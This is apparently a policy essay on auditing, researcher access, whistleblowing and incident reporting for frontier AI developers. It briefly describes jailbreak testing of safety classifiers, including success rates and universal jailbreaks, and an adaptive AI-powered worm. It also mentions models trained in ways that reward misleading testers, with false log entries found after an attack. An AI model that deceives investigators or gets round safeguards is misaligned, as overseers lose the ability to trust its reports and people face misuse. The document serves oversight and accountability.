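The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They also want people to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but don't choose one.

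The audit market will be small, which makes auditors more dependent on each client. If three firms shared eight developers, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost it between a third and half of its audit income. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the act, so legislators could reduce the pressure on auditors by adding the audit fees to that charge and letting a state agency assign the auditors. Developers would dislike being assigned auditors they don't know, but they could keep their security rules.

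The main objection to outside auditing is that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues say standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and companies typically set the terms in confidential contracts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. An unqualified auditor that follows a checklist may do harm, because the company can cite the auditor's approval.

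Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit body that could inspect and bar them, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Private firms would do the audits, since governments struggle to hire enough experts, and the government would approve the standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR and UL Solutions, so the plan could bring their employers work. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is a reason for the inspecting body to be independent of those organisations.

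The lack of standards is a stronger argument against auditing whether a model is safe than against auditing whether a company kept its promises, since checking dates in a log, for example, needs little new science. The Illinois audit is mostly of the second kind, and developers have until 2028 to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before then, which would also show what the standards lack.

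### What the EU Code promises researchers

Researchers can check how a model behaves when someone tries hard to misuse it, which auditors of paperwork can't. The European Commission's Code of Practice gives researchers a role before and after release.

Before release, a signatory must appoint qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company could qualify for this second exception by advertising terms that few experts would accept, so it should publish the advertisement and the number of applicants.

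After release, the signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its hidden reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them in court or by technical means such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

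They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which lets the developer delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The ordinary limit is about six weeks, close to the 45 days normally allowed by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. A fault in a model can take longer to fix than one in ordinary software, because it may require retraining. In that case, the developer could let the researcher publish the flaw's existence and effects but keep the exact method secret.

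The Code doesn't define an adequate number, but a public test offers a rough guide. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to get past the classifiers meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. By its count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight levels, or about one per 925 hours, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

The Code considers 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Five evaluators would work 800 hours in that time. If they were as productive per hour as the participants, they would have about a 58% chance of one full success and about a 19% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Professionals should do better than volunteers, though a company's defences may also have improved since. Even so, if a handful of evaluators find no flaws in the defences, that is weak evidence that none exist.

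### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

The Code protects only evaluators the developer has accepted, so it doesn't cover a graduate student who tests the model through an ordinary account. A student who asks 500 disguised questions about pathogens is hard for the developer's detector to distinguish from a criminal. The enforcement system may ban the account, and the student would then lose access to the model and the evidence from the tests.

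In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Independent reviewers could vet applicants, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

American law only partly protects researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue or ban researchers, and it is unclear whether testing a hiring tool for racial bias counts as security research.

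Criminals could call themselves researchers, so Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to be narrow and conditional on established good practice, so that victims still have someone to hold liable. A developer could give registered researchers labelled accounts that are exempt from the automatic ban, and let anyone else who was banned while testing recover their account by submitting the flaw and a record of the tests. This would help the student without giving criminals advance permission.

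Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. When OpenAI started paying for reports of security flaws in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's outputs, arguing that they didn't suit that kind of programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered rewards for jailbreaks in particular areas, such as biology. The companies choose the topics these programmes cover, so someone who notices that a model gives wrong drug doses in Spanish may find no reward and no clear place to report it.

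Longpre and others proposed in 2025 that every developer accept reports of all kinds of flaws on a standard form. A coordinating centre would pass on any flaw that affects several companies, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. The software industry has had similar arrangements for decades. The centre would hold a collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security and limits on who could see them.

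### What the laws offer staff

Staff may know things that no outsider would think to ask about, such as a warning that an executive dismissed. The laws that protect them when they pass this on vary a great deal:

| Rule | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose work covers critical safety incidents | Serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | The employee can sue and recover legal fees |
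| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | The state's general whistleblower law |
| New York | Employees, former employees and contractors, under general labour law | Breaches of law, or a substantial danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | The worker can sue |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or an authority; the press in some cases | National courts; the employer must show that a dismissal had another reason |
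| EU Code | Anyone who learned of a systemic risk through work for the developer | Systemic risks, even if no law was broken | Competent authorities | None of its own |

New York's frontier law has no whistleblower section. According to MultiState, its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said existing labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. That older law protects a wider range of workers than the new laws elsewhere. The 50,000 outside workers who rated Anthropic's models while the weapons filters were off were well placed to notice dangerous answers, but they would probably not count as covered employees in California or Illinois.

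Another weakness in Illinois is that the senate text bans retaliation but doesn't make it punishable by a fine, and the act gives nobody a right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the older state law. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut adopted rules similar to California's, and that its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

The two clauses written for frontier developers would have done little in the Tumbler Ridge case if a reviewer had told Canadian police about the attacker's account. The threat was to far fewer than 50 people, neither state lists Canadian police as an authority to report to, and the decision being reported probably broke no AI law.

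The EU's protection is the widest, but it would probably help few employees in the United States, where most frontier developers have most of their staff. It also covers breaches of law, so it might not help someone worried about a dangerous but legal project. The Code partly fills this gap by listing non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but this is only one of several examples, and the duty itself is to take "appropriate measures". The experts who led the drafting thought existing protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* similarly found that the California expert group's advice fell short of international best practice.

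### An internal channel that people will use

California and Illinois require large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, to update those employees every month, and to pass the reports to directors and officers each quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it.

Leaving a name off a report may not keep the employee anonymous. If only six people knew that the company had skipped a test, a report about it must have come from one of them. An outside firm that runs the reporting channel can withhold identifying details, or wait to pass the report on until more people know. It should also let the employee answer questions without giving a name, because investigators who can't ask questions often have to close the case.

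Staff also need to be free to raise concerns outside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. A company should tell staff in writing that they can contact an authority without using the internal channel first, because reporting internally first gives managers early warning of the complaint.

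A lack of reports might mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. The Code suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to speak up. The company can also use these surveys to ask whether staff have seen a serious safety problem in the past year. If 100 out of 2,000 employees have seen one and the channel received 15 reports, most of them kept quiet, told their manager or went outside the company. The company can track that gap from year to year, as long as it counts several reports of the same problem as one.

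### Where the public can report

California, New York and Illinois must each provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The form asks for the same details as a developer's own report, including why the event qualifies under the law and whether it was linked to internal use. An ordinary person can rarely answer those two questions. Someone whose father died after a wrong drug dose can't know whether the developer had lost control of its model, and the death qualifies only if it had. In New York and Illinois, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

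The state could probably read every complaint, though officials may worry that there would be too many. If one in a million of the developer's daily conversations led to a report, the state would receive 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. At ten minutes each, three or four people could read them all. The better reason to filter reports is that many would concern matters the office has no power over, which it could pass to consumer or health authorities.

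In the EU, signatories to the Code have to tell users and business customers how to report serious incidents directly to the company or the authorities. Anyone can also complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. Once the rules for hiring tools apply, for example, a rejected applicant who suspects that an AI read their CV could complain.

### Incident databases and what they miss

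Public databases collect cases that no authority has to publish. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on press coverage and public submissions. Brundage and colleagues tested their list of risks against its 300 most recent entries and found that the list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is useful evidence about the harms that get noticed, but it can't show whether the list covers harms that go unnoticed.

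Journalists notice deaths, lawsuits and embarrassing mistakes by famous products. They seldom hear about a private conversation that went wrong, or about thousands of applicants who each lost one interview. Companies can hide more cases by settling claims on condition that the victim stays silent. An incident database also doesn't record how often people use each product, so a popular model will tend to have more entries than an obscure one, even if the popular one is safer.

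Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method would give a rough estimate of how many incidents go unrecorded. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents for a year, a second lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second has 15% of the first one's incidents, which suggests that it has 15% of all incidents. The total would then be about 1,000, of which the two databases together list only 320. Since both depend on the same news coverage, they overlap more than independent lists would, so the true total is probably higher.

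### The case for reporting beyond frontier developers

All these channels are weakest for AI that no frontier developer controls. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab and dated October 2026, argues that New York should widen its incident reporting system. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. No developer would see such an attack in its logs. The paper also notes that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that about half of the downloads were for tools designed to work in unconstrained environments.

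Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use, instead of by training compute alone. They would have everyone in the supply chain report, including the companies that host and adapt open models. They want cheaper ways to report and strict rules on conflicts of interest, because the current law gives some companies a reason not to report. They also warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable remedy yet. The false log entries that METR found after the Hugging Face attack are an example.

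Their summary of the RAISE Act mentions regular audits, which the final law doesn't contain, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The Toronto worm was a demonstration, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how likely it is. A larger difficulty is deciding who must report incidents. A small firm that adapts an open model may not know that it has had one, and a hobbyist has no compliance staff. It would be more realistic to start by requiring reports from cloud companies and businesses that sell agents, and to let anyone else report voluntarily. New York's office probably can't impose even that requirement by itself, because the act applies only to frontier models.

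A frontier developer can still help by forwarding the reports its staff sometimes receive about other companies' models, or about copies of its own open models, instead of closing the ticket.

### A specimen clause

The vague version would be familiar to anyone who has read a company's safety page:

> We welcome external scrutiny, work with independent experts, and encourage employees and users to raise concerns.

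A checkable version would be:

> Every year from 2027, an outside firm will audit every promise in this document. The board's safety committee will choose the firm, which may not sell us anything else, and will change firms at least every five years. The auditor will draw its own samples and may test any model, including those we use only internally. Its report will be ready by 30 September and will state its level of assurance and the changes that would make it out of date. If we make one of those changes, we will announce it within seven days. We will send the full report to the EU AI Office and the responsible authorities in California, New York and Illinois within two days, and publish it within 30 days with a reason for each redaction. If the report is late, we will not release a new model until we have published it. We will give at least 20 outside evaluators free access to each of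 our most capable models for at least 20 working days, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish how we chose them. We will not sue or ban anyone who tests in good faith under our published rules, and will restore any such tester's account that we suspend by mistake within two working days. We will acknowledge every reported flaw within three working days. Researchers may publish after 30 working days, and only an outside coordinator may extend that. Current and former staff and contractors may report concerns anonymously through a channel run by an outside firm, or go straight to a public authority, and none of our contracts will prevent this. The channel's operator will reply within seven days, update the person every month, and send reports about executives only to the board's safety committee. The auditor will survey staff each year and publish how many saw a serious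 problem and how many reported one. Anyone may report harm on a public form, without an account, in every language we support. We will answer within 14 days and forward reports about other companies' models to those companies. Every six months we will publish how many flaws, staff concerns and public reports we received and what we did about them.

With 20 evaluators working full time, the company would get 3,200 hours of testing instead of 800, and the chance of finding a universal jailbreak would rise from 19% to 58%, based on figures from Anthropic's public test. Starting the audits in 2027 lets the company practice before the Illinois duty begins. Illinois doesn't require the company to send officials the full report, but it does exempt unredacted audits from freedom-of-information requests. The company would need to confirm that the other three authorities can also protect the report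 from disclosure.

The ban on other services may be hard to keep at first, because few firms understand frontier models and the developer may already pay some of them for testing. If no qualified firm is free of such ties, the developer should disclose the tie in the published report instead of postponing the audit.
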